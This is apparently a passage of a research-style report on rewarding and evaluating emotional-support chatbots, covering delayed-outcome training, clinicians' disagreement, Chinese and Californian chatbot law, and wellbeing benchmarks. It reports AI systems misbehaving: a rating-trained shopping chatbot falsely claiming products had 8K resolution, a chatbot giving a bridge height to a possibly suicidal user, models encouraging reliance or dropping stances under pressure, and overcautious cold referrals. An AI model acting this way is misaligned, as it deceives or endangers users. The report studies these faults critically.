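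The company can measure declining use without asking people anything, but it is the most ambiguous of the four signals. The woman might stop writing because she has found a job, given up or switched to another chatbot she prefers. Combining signals would make them harder to exploit, since a chatbot that drove people away would probably get poor survey answers from those who replied. But the company would also have to hold more information about each person.

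The measurement is difficult, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, and critics might consider it too noisy and intrusive to attempt. Anderson and colleagues call for signals that are voluntary, minimal and designed to protect privacy. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. That is a good argument for measuring outcomes but a weaker one for training on them, because an evaluation can use a few thousand volunteers while training needs a continuing supply of data.

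### Systems trained on later outcomes

No developer appears to have published a support chatbot trained on its users' own wellbeing weeks after they used it. The closest work on dialogue is *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), in which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses.

They argue that a customer who rates a shopping chatbot right after the conversation is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can influence that prediction, so training on immediate ratings rewards it for making customers too optimistic. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer required, when neither did.

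Liang and colleagues delayed the rating. A language model plays a customer who chats with the chatbot, decides whether to buy, learns from a simulation whether the product meets the requirement, and only then rates the service. The simulation may contain mistakes, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer.

The researchers then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots, half with each version. Utility in the table is −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

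| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return a purchase | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Users could hardly tell the better adviser from the worse one before they learned the outcome. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can hide a bad result, and that delaying the rating can help even when the outcome is simulated. The benefit for sycophancy was much smaller. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after hindsight training.

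Emotional support lacks the checkable outcomes that made the shopping study work. The shopping simulation had access to facts such as whether a product had 8K resolution, and the researchers gave participants their requirements and revealed the outcome in the same session. Nobody can look up whether the woman will be glad next spring that she lived on her savings. A language model could write a plausible account of her year, but training on it would have the same weakness as training on RLVER's simulated emotions.

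Developers of recommender systems, which choose videos or other items for people, do train on real delayed outcomes. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes an algorithm that learns from whether viewers come back, typically the next day. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) presents a method for rewards that take several weeks to arrive, which predicts the eventual reward and updates the prediction as early signs appear. In a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, this method did significantly better than methods that relied on short-term signals or waited for the full result.

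A company can therefore overcome the technical problem of delay, at least if it has a huge audience and can record the outcome automatically. But the easiest outcome for these systems to record is whether people return, and *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites research showing that people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. By that measure, a lonely man who opens a companion app every night would count as a success even if he did so only out of habit.

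Language model developers have also used retention, though less directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. The researchers justify this reward partly by its correlation with long-term retention. Across ten earlier updates, the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions correlated at 0.95, so the model predicted this immediate reaction very well, but the result is not evidence about wellbeing. The researchers warn that the reward would give too much weight to positive tone if developers used it alone.

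### Paternalism and the right to comfort

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A chatbot that refused to help the woman withdraw her savings would be paternalistic, because the money is hers. Telling her about the tax would help her make an informed decision and leave that decision to her, so it wouldn't be paternalistic. The difficult cases are in between, such as when a coach raises her job search every evening after she has said she doesn't want to discuss it.

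Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection by proposing that users have a choice, are given reasons and can overrule the model. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to audit them. But a voluntary mode will mostly attract people who already want a challenge, while someone who is avoiding a problem may prefer the concierge. Switching that person to the coach would again be paternalistic. One compromise is to let people choose the coach on a good day and leave it whenever they like, as they might with a personal trainer.

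People may also want comfort for its own sake. The woman was entitled to an hour of sympathy on the night she lost her job, whether or not it helped her in the following months. Because the mode would be voluntary, she could still get that sympathy from an ordinary chatbot. But a model rewarded only for how users feel a month later would earn nothing for comfort that helped only that evening. Momentary mood is part of wellbeing too, so developers should give it some weight alongside later outcomes.

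### Contested theories and missing information

Developers would also have to choose a theory of wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues recommend that studies use established instruments, such as the PERMA-Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, but don't want to commit developers to a single philosophical doctrine. They would treat support, truthfulness and the user's agency as separate training targets, weighted according to the situation and the chosen role.

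Someone still has to decide how much weight each score gets. If the woman takes a job in another city, her accomplishment score might rise from 5 to 8 while her relationships score falls from 8 to 5. Her average would stay the same, so whether the chatbot advised her well depends on which score matters more. She could decide that herself, although people's priorities change and she may not know hers until she has moved. People agree more easily about bad outcomes. Under almost any theory of wellbeing, it is bad if she runs out of money because she misunderstood the tax, so developers could begin with such failures.

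It is also doubtful whether a model can know someone's interests from text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer. The woman may have a husband with a good salary, or an illness that makes rest the sensible choice. A friend would already know this, but a chatbot has to ask, and it hears only her side. This favours a coach that asks questions before challenging anyone, and challenges less when the answers leave it unsure.

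### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they train for

OpenAI's public statements have moved towards long-term benefit while continuing to stress autonomy. The April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. Four months later, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company's goal was not to hold people's attention and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. It added that when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer.

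In October 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to recognise when people treat it as a primary source of emotional support and to encourage them to contact other people and professionals. OpenAI reported a 65 to 80 percent reduction in unsatisfactory responses, based on its own tests and clinicians' reviews. In March 2026, it said it was committed to optimising responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier is reasonable, since a long session may be useful, but it lets OpenAI decide which time is beneficial.

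Critics who doubt that companies will train people to need them less can point to other statements by OpenAI. In August 2025, it also said that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and that people it helps will want to subscribe long term. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that people on individual plans sent roughly 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. They had also tried about twice as many kinds of task, so the growth doesn't necessarily reflect emotional dependence. The woman could find a job, stop discussing it and keep using ChatGPT for recipes. A companion app that sells only company would lose her, so its developer has a stronger incentive to keep her talking.

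Anthropic leaves more to its models' judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) tell Claude to give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. They list the user's right to decide about their own life alongside wellbeing. They generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, and warn that a model taught to always recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, could learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user.

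OpenAI prefers a published chain of command, which determines whose instructions the model follows when they conflict. It says it does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity autonomously, because training them to decide which instructions to obey on that basis would make the company a judge of morality. For the woman's savings, the two approaches might produce a similar reply that expresses concern, asks a few questions and respects her decision. They would differ more when her instructions conflict with her apparent interests, for example if she told the chatbot never to mention job applications again. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement in such cases, while OpenAI gives her instruction more weight within its safety rules.

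Some of OpenAI's measures, such as reminders to take a break during long sessions, change the product instead of the model. Anderson and colleagues argue that features like these will keep conflicting with a model trained for approval. They offer no experiment to support this, but Shi and colleagues found that instructions about tone did little to change sycophancy, which suggests that some habits need different training.

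None of these company statements describes a reward based on how users fare weeks later. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. In that process, a response ranks highly if it matches a written description of care, and the ranking happens before anyone could know whether the response helped.

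## Whose idea of emotional safety the data contains

Somebody has to decide what care looks like before Anthropic can rank responses against a written description of it. Clinicians who rate replies and crowdworkers who label them make the same kind of decision. The worry is that labeling a reply "good" or "safe" applies a norm set by a fairly small group, whose needs differ from those of users. A model trained on the labels may then apply that group's idea of emotional safety to everyone.

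Some labels depend on norms more than others. Two people with opposite views about grief can agree that "What happened?" is a question. But the filter that produced ESConv favoured conversations after which the help-seeker felt less upset, so relief within half an hour counts as a sign of good support. EPITOME gives no points for advice alone, which implies a view about what people in distress should get from a stranger. Norms enter the data wherever somebody decides which replies to keep, reward or throw away, even if no label contains the word "safe".

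### One reply under different standards

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he likes talking to it more than to people. It replies, "I'm so glad. I'll always be here for you, and I'll never judge you."

A crowdworker who had passed ESConv's counselling tutorial could reasonably label this reply Affirmation and Reassurance, and the man might press the thumbs-up button. Both would be judging roughly whether he feels better by the end of the chat.

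OpenAI would probably count the same reply as a failure. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's "taxonomies", detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour. OpenAI uses the one on emotional reliance to look for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In OpenAI's published sample reply to almost exactly this message, ChatGPT thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what other people give him and not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. Many people would find that considerate, though a man whose friend has just let him down might feel corrected.

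Companies also appoint ethics boards. The Hume Initiative, whose ethics committee includes Hume AI's founder Alan Cowen, holds that technology should serve emotional wellbeing above all else, and that AI should distinguish good reasons for engagement from bad ones. It counts emotional insecurity and compulsive tendencies among the bad reasons, so the committee would probably want to know why the man keeps coming back. It also lists "an unhealthy inclination to outrage and moral condemnation". That fits some arguments on social media, but a woman whose employer has withheld her wages has good reason to be outraged, and a chatbot trained to calm her down might talk her out of a justified complaint.

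The committee includes AI researchers, social scientists and lawyers. Among its members are Cowen, the company's founder, and Dacher Keltner, his co-author on the research into 27 varieties of emotion. They know the subject well, but with Cowen as a member, the committee is not an independent check on the company's approach.

### What OpenAI's clinicians agreed on

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the October 2025 update by writing ideal responses, analysing and rating the model's replies, or advising on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies and found that the new GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

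The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77 percent of cases, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. The reliability depends on the share of replies they approved, which OpenAI doesn't report. If they approved half, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved 80 percent, they would have agreed 68 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

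The percentage also can't show what kind of disagreement the clinicians had. Agreement of 74 percent, the middle of the range, could arise, for example, if all the clinicians shared a standard and each independently departed from it in about 15 percent of cases, through haste or honest uncertainty. Two of them would then agree about 74 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and a majority vote among many clinicians would nearly always recover the standard. But two random clinicians would also agree about 74 percent of the time if they came from two schools of roughly equal size, whose members always agreed with each other and disagreed with the other school on about 52 percent of replies. Adding more raters would then only reveal which school had slightly more members.

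The new model scored 91 to 97 percent on OpenAI's automated tests, which is higher than the rate at which clinicians agreed. The scores can be higher because the tests measure compliance with the company's taxonomies. OpenAI writes the definitions and has outside experts review them. Once OpenAI has settled a disputed question in a taxonomy, a model can follow the taxonomy perfectly even if a sizeable minority of clinicians would have preferred another reply.

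In May 2026 OpenAI extended the clinicians' influence from single replies to what ChatGPT remembers about a user's earlier distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, short notes about previous conversations used only when there is a serious risk. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long the model should use it. In OpenAI's internal tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the rate of safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI gives no figure for how far the clinicians agreed about the rules.

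### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, examined why experts disagree. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, self-harm and addiction. After practising together for 90 minutes, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

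The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and many researchers treat values below 0.40 as poor.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, or how clearly a reply states the limits of a chatbot. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 96 percent of those that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews, both gave sensible reasons for their scores. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert C gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't determine how isolated users are or whom they can turn to.

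In the interviews, the psychiatrists also described different general priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B put more weight on whether the person would feel understood and then seek help, and Expert C stressed culture and stage of life. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging the ratings produces a standard none of the psychiatrists holds.

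The result on boundaries supports this well, but in the rest of the study the experts disagreed less than the reliability figures suggest. Their ratings were typically about half a point from the average of the three. An intraclass correlation can be low even when raters are close together, if the replies hardly differ in quality. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every quality, but interprets Expert C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm scales as a sign that C saw the most danger. If 5 is best, C saw the least danger, which is more plausible because C would otherwise have considered almost every reply from four mainstream models gravely harmful.

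In the paper's table, disagreement was slightly higher for replies about hallucinations than for replies about suicide (average deviations of 0.602 and 0.598 points), although the paper claims it was clearly worst for suicide. Even the topic with the least disagreement, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, had an average deviation of 0.461 points.

Other clinicians have agreed much more closely when rating how chatbots handle suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians sorted chatbot behaviour into best practice, suboptimal and high potential for harm, with a reliability of about 0.77. That study also had a boundaries category, but its raters objected to specific things, such as naming a suicide method or diagnosing the user. It is easier to agree on whether a chatbot made a diagnosis than on whether it was clear enough about its limits. In *Multi-Objective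 Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of replies and agreed more often about which was safer than about which was better overall.

Agreement also varies with the quality being judged. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts rated 60 examples of emotional support. Their agreement was 0.80 on whether a reply soothes the user, but only 0.40 on whether it endorses what the user thinks. Developers who want warmth without sycophancy therefore have reliable labels only for warmth.

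### Turning several standards into one target

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each reply, so when raters disagree, developers usually average their scores. In the invented ratings below, one psychiatrist doesn't mind whether a reply includes the reminder "I'm an AI, not a professional", one finds the reminder cold and one insists on it.

| Rater | With the reminder | Without it |
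|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind | 4 | 4 |
| Finds it cold | 2 | 5 |
| Insists on it | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 |

The averages are equal, so the model learns nothing about the reminder, even though two of the three raters feel strongly about it. If the developer replaced the indifferent psychiatrist with another who insists on the reminder, the averages would be 4.0 and 3.0, and the model would learn to give it every time. A replacement who finds the reminder cold would reverse the averages. A rater's availability could therefore change how the chatbot responds to millions of users.

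Another method is to leave out whatever experts can't agree on. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains therapy chatbots with scores from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess therapists. It excludes two of the scale's dimensions, guided discovery (in which the therapist asks questions that help clients reach their own conclusions) and the application of cognitive behavioural techniques. Both are central to cognitive behavioural therapy, but raters' scores for them agreed too weakly (0.35 or less), and the paper reports that excluding them made the reward easier to learn. The decision was reasonable, since a model learns little from a noisy reward, but it means the model is trained mainly on the parts of therapy that are easiest to score.

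A developer can also write a stricter rule, as OpenAI does with its taxonomies. Raters will then agree more, because the developer has already settled the question for them.

Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping each expert's ratings and training models on the disagreement between them. A model could then learn that clinicians differ about reminders and adapt to the user instead of following the average rating. This makes sense for tone, advice and disclaimers. It works less well in an emergency, when someone has to decide whether the chatbot gives a crisis number and the user may be in no state to choose.

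### Culture and background

So far all the disagreement has been among people with similar professional training, and users vary far more. Barrett and colleagues describe cultural differences in their review of facial expressions, so an annotator from one country may mislabel a face from another. For safety ratings, Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, a dataset from a deliberately diverse group of raters whose demographic characteristics systematically predicted substantial disagreement.

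Much of the evidence on emotional chatbots comes from people in the United States and Britain, mainly crowdworkers and trial participants. OpenAI's clinicians have worked in many more countries, but medical training may have given them similar ideas about what a distressed person needs.

A majority vote can hide a minority's view completely. For example, 100 annotators might vote on whether a reply that offers a prayer is appropriate. Eighty are not religious, and 16 of them approve. The other 20 are religious, and all of them approve. Only 36 of the 100 approve, so the label is "inappropriate", and the religious annotators couldn't have changed it because they were already unanimous. If half of the chatbot's users are religious and users feel the same way as annotators, 60 percent of them would approve of the reply.

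The strategy labels can't show these differences in what people want. ESConv has a label for suggestions, but none for whether a suggestion involved the user's family, faith or doctor. A developer could use the labels to count how often supporters gave advice, but not to identify which users wanted advice to talk to an aunt or a priest.

Expert C, a psychiatrist, told the researchers that a response that works for one cultural community might be completely wrong for another. This is plausible, but it is based on one person's experience, not a measurement. It would also be a mistake to use people's nationality to guess what they want, since two sisters from the same town may want opposite things after a funeral. A chatbot can ask people what they want, unless its training has taught it to respond to everyone in the same way, as happened with the simulated users who hid what they wanted.

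Companies, clinicians and lawmakers in both China and California agree that a chatbot should respond to signs of suicide by directing the person towards human help. Many users would also choose a human therapist over a language model. People disagree about which human should help, how soon the chatbot should refer someone, and who should make these decisions.

### Emotional harm in Chinese and Californian law

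China's rules on AI companions are more detailed than California's. Its Interim Measures for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't offer such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers a similar category and defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

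| | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Bans excessive catering to users that induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships | No rule |
| Manipulation | Bans emotional manipulation into unreasonable decisions that harm the user's rights or interests | No rule |
| Suicidal users | Provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact | Operator must have a protocol that includes referral to a crisis service |
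| Long sessions | Reminder after every two hours | Reminder at least every three hours, for users known to be minors |
| Children | No virtual relatives or partners for minors | Disclosure that it is AI; measures against sexual content |
| Training data | Must have lawful sources and fit "socialist core values" | No rule |
| Penalty | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where lives or health are harmed | Lawsuits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

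Neither law gives a general definition of emotional harm. The Chinese rules list things a provider must not do but don't specify how much dependence is too much. Their wording on dependence resembles OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance, since both refer to damage to real relationships. If the chatbot's promise to always be there led the lonely man to drop his friends, it might violate the Chinese rule. The promise would probably be legal in California if he knew he was talking to a machine.

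The full text of the Measures, translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact. It requires them to act when a user is suffering a major financial loss, including by calling a guardian or emergency contact. If the woman who lost her job were being swindled out of her retirement savings, a Chinese provider that noticed might have to tell her husband, whereas SB 243 would leave that decision to her.

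Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), compares a draft of the Measures with laws in California and New York. She describes the American approach as procedural, meaning that adults decide for themselves what relationship to have with a chatbot and the law intervenes in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. California has since moved further towards protecting children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. It requires operators to assess risks and, in certain cases, to tell parents if their child has threatened self-harm (L.A. Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill.

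That bill came closer to a definition. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, written before the final vote, the harms it covered included "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". To apply that standard, a court would have to imagine a typical child, much as a majority label represents a typical annotator. An unusually lonely or anxious child might suffer more than a typical child would.

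### A bereaved user who wants religious consolation

A man whose mother died last week asks a chatbot, "Please tell me she's with God." The chatbot could say that she is, which would affirm something it has no way of knowing. It could decline to discuss religion and recommend a grief counsellor, which might feel like a rejection. Or it could write, "In your faith, she is with God, and I can see how much you need that tonight. Would you like a prayer from your tradition, or would you rather tell me about her?"

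The last reply seems the best one to start with. It uses the man's own terms without implying that the chatbot shares his belief, and it lets him decide what happens next. A devout user may still find "your faith tells you" rather distant. The chatbot can make up for this with the prayer itself, but it shouldn't promise to pray for him, for the same reason it shouldn't claim to have lost a job.

Annotators may disagree about all of this. OpenAI tells its models to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress. Psychiatrists don't ordinarily treat a belief shared by someone's religious community as a delusion, so a sensible reading of the rule allows consolation. But if the man adds that he felt his mother sit down beside him last night, one annotator might recognise a common experience of grief and another might label it a hallucination. The Stanford psychiatrists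 disagreed more about replies to hallucinations than about any other kind.

In China, the Measures ban content that conducts "illegal religious activities", not every mention of God. But a cautious company may decide that filtering out all prayers is cheaper than working out which ones are legal. A model trained on its data would then have few examples of religious comfort to learn from.

### A hotline referral that feels like rejection

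After spending an hour working up the courage to tell someone, a young woman writes to a companion chatbot that she doesn't want to be alive any more. It replies with a crisis line number and says that it is an AI and can't help with this, and she closes the app.

A California operator could point out that the reply contained the referral SB 243 requires. Expert A might accept it because it contains nothing harmful and directs her to professionals. It also includes the kind of disclaimer Expert C wanted. Expert B would probably mark it down. B told the researchers that a response can be perfectly safe yet so cold or generic that the person leaves and doesn't try again.

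These standards conflict less than they seem to. SB 243 requires a referral but doesn't require the chatbot to end the conversation. One of OpenAI's sample replies is to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. It acknowledges his fear, offers calming exercises, and suggests a doctor, a friend or the 988 crisis line. It then tells him that he is not in trouble and asks which part frightens him most. The young woman's chatbot could reply similarly but mention the crisis line earlier, because the danger is more immediate.

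Users' ratings shouldn't decide whether the referral appears. If people who feel rejected by it give it a thumbs-down and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings, the model may learn to leave it out. Missing signs of suicide risk is also dangerous. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*, Stanford researchers told a chatbot marketed for mental health that they had just lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York. The chatbot offered sympathy and then gave the height of a bridge.

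Researchers would need to compare different ways of making the referral by whether people kept talking, contacted the service and were safe the next day. California won't collect that information. From July 2027, operators there must report their protocols and the number of referrals they issued each year, but a high number could mean either that many users were in danger or that the chatbot refers everyone who sounds sad to a hotline.

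### Who supplied the conversations

The norms in emotional data also depend on whose conversations a developer can get, and on what terms. The crowdworkers who created EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv were paid to write for researchers. People who posted about an anxiety attack on TalkLife or Reddit were looking for help, and researchers collected their posts afterwards. Therabot's experts and the Stanford psychiatry team invented the patients' messages so they wouldn't have to use those of real patients.

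Therapy conversations are the most valuable source of data and also the most private. Talkspace, an online therapy company, says it trained its chatbot Tee partly on its database of text messages between therapists and clients. It also used thousands of invented scenarios, including the Stanford question about bridges. Therapists oversee the chatbot and can direct someone in crisis to an emergency room or ask the police to check on them. The Hindustan Times article doesn't mention whether clients agreed to this use of their messages.

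Clients' consent would matter even if Talkspace removed every name. Someone who tells a therapist about an affair is writing to get treatment, and the messages also describe a spouse who never agreed to anything. Asking for consent can also change the data. Clients who are ashamed of their problems, or who come from communities where therapy carries a stigma, may be more likely to refuse, and the model will learn less about how to talk to them. People who couldn't find or afford a therapist aren't in the database, although they may be the ones most likely to use a chatbot.

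The therapists' replies reflect the norms of therapy. A therapist who has known a client for six months can tell him bluntly that he is making excuses because they both remember the previous twenty sessions, but a chatbot that copies the sentence will be saying it to a stranger.

China's Measures bar providers from training on sensitive personal information from users' chats without separate consent, unless another law allows it. Providers also need explicit consent or a legal basis to share chats with third parties, and they must let users copy and delete their history. A companion app's provider would therefore have to ask a user specifically for permission to train on her account of her depression. If she agreed and later changed her mind, she could delete the conversation from her history, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it would be much harder.

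## How to test whether a model serves its users' wellbeing

Once a developer has settled on a standard for good replies, they still need to find out whether the model meets it and whether people who use the model are better off. Researchers can study single replies, simulated conversations, real conversations or users' lives afterwards. The methods later in this list usually cost more but come closer to measuring wellbeing.

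| What researchers observe | What this can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies, which people rate | Which reply raters prefer or consider safe | How the model behaves when a user persists |
| Simulated conversations, which a model judge grades | How different models behave in the same situation, including a dangerous one | How often the situation arises, or how a real user would react |
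| Real conversations | What users talk about, and roughly how often a fault occurs | What happens after the user closes the app |
| Users, whom researchers contact again later | How people fare and, with random assignment, whether the chatbot made the difference | Which replies mattered |

Rating single replies takes little effort and catches faults that one message can reveal, such as giving the height of a bridge to somebody who may be suicidal. Other faults appear only when the user puts pressure on the model. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to help choose between a stable but stagnant job and an offer in another city. Terra began by asking about affordability and career growth. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down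 this offer." After the user challenged it again, it said it had been too certain and returned to the trade-offs. A rater who saw only the first or last reply would have found little wrong.

### Benchmarks that simulate whole conversations

ImpactBench, which a team led from the MIT Media Lab released in October 2026, tests ten models in four steps:

1. The researchers turn material from 26 benchmarks into 809 metrics. Of these, 460 describe something a model should do and 349 describe something it should avoid.
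2. A language model writes three scenarios for each metric, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version.
3. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the user for up to six turns. It has a hidden aim, which is to make the tested model fail.
4. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

Testing ten models on six scenarios per metric produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 percent of the evaluations for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 percent of the rest. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that this gap doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder, because the two sets of metrics test different things. But the models varied far more in avoiding harm. The best model did so 39 percentage points more often than the worst, compared with a difference of 16 points for desirable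 behaviour.

Models showed the same gap in emotional support. On the metrics for mental and emotional health, they did what they should in 79.1 percent of conversations, but their rate of avoiding harm was 26 points lower. In one conversation, a user felt unheard after complaining to a sister about work. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. When the user persisted with the comparison, it described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". Its disclosure that it lacked human empathy did not prevent this fault.

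Some of the worst results may be due to the metrics rather than the models. Only 1 conversation in 60 passed a metric that penalizes inviting the user to continue or come back. If "Do you want to tell me more?" counts as such an invitation, asking a question, the most common support strategy in ESConv, would often fail. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues similarly doubt seven metrics on intruding into users' planning, which the models failed in all 420 conversations, and want to audit them before attributing the failures to the models.

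*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) focuses on more dangerous conversations. It has 200 vignettes, each describing a patient for a language model to play. Over up to 20 turns, most patients gradually reveal suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes several at once, but 40 are not at risk. The researchers tested 33 models with different instructions and reasoning settings, for a total of 125 configurations.

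Overall scores ranged from 81.2 to 99.0 out of 100. The configurations averaged 99.8 for supportive conversation but 79.9 for risk exploration, which includes asking how immediate the danger is and what protects the person. The lowest risk exploration score was 22.1. A model can therefore sound supportive without finding out whether someone has a plan to kill themselves.

Telling the models to be warm and to listen before making suggestions did not reliably help. In 61 matched comparisons, these instructions raised the risk-handling score 24 times and lowered it 37 times, and the average change was close to zero. However, the weakest configuration gained 17.9 points, so a prompt that slightly harms one model can greatly improve another.

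*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, reports much worse results. It uses 50 simulated patients, created with clinical psychologists, each with a four-paragraph life story. A model judge grades every session from 1 to 6 on five scales: clinical competence, professional conduct, response to the patient, the therapeutic relationship, and faults typical of AI, such as long-windedness. All 12 models averaged below 4. They did worse in longer conversations and with patients who had severe symptoms, and larger models were not reliably better.

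Each benchmark leads to a different conclusion about whether chatbots give good emotional support. MindEval's models are older, which may explain part of the difference, but four models appear in both of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Model | K-Bench: overall score, all configurations | ImpactBench: desirable behaviour shown | ImpactBench: harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.5–98.1 | 75.1% | 68.4% |
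| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.6–97.6 | 74.9% | 66.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.4–97.5 | 62.7% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3–97.6 | 59.2% | 29.8% |

These models score within 2 points of one another on K-Bench, but ImpactBench shows a gap of almost 39 points in how often they avoid harm. K-Bench mainly checks whether a model responds as a competent helper would when a patient discloses a risk, whereas in ImpactBench a simulated user tries to draw the model into a particular fault, on subjects from law to homework. A model could respond well to a suicidal user and still flatter another user about a bad investment, and its developer could truthfully advertise whichever score looked better.

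### Whether the simulated users are realistic

All three benchmarks use a language model to play a person, as RLVER does with SAGE's simulated users. Each team used a different method to check how well the model imitated a person.

For MindEval, ten psychologists posed as patients, and Pombal and colleagues compared 432 of their messages with messages from language models playing the same patients. The benchmark's prompt produced the text closest to the psychologists' in content and style. Without instructions about format, the simulated patients wrote almost ten times as much as the psychologists. This shows that the prompt helps models write like psychologists playing patients, but the comparison didn't include real patients.

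Vowels and colleagues compared the simulated patients' words with 50 conversations between real users and Amanda, a voice-based support chatbot, and found substantial overlap. But the studies that recorded those conversations had excluded people at risk, so the researchers had no human comparison for the at-risk simulated patients, who matter most to K-Bench. They also compared chunks of about 20 words, which can show that a patient sounds right but not that she reacts as a person would. If the woman who lost her job felt patronised, she might give one-word answers or close the app, while a simulated patient may carry on confiding.

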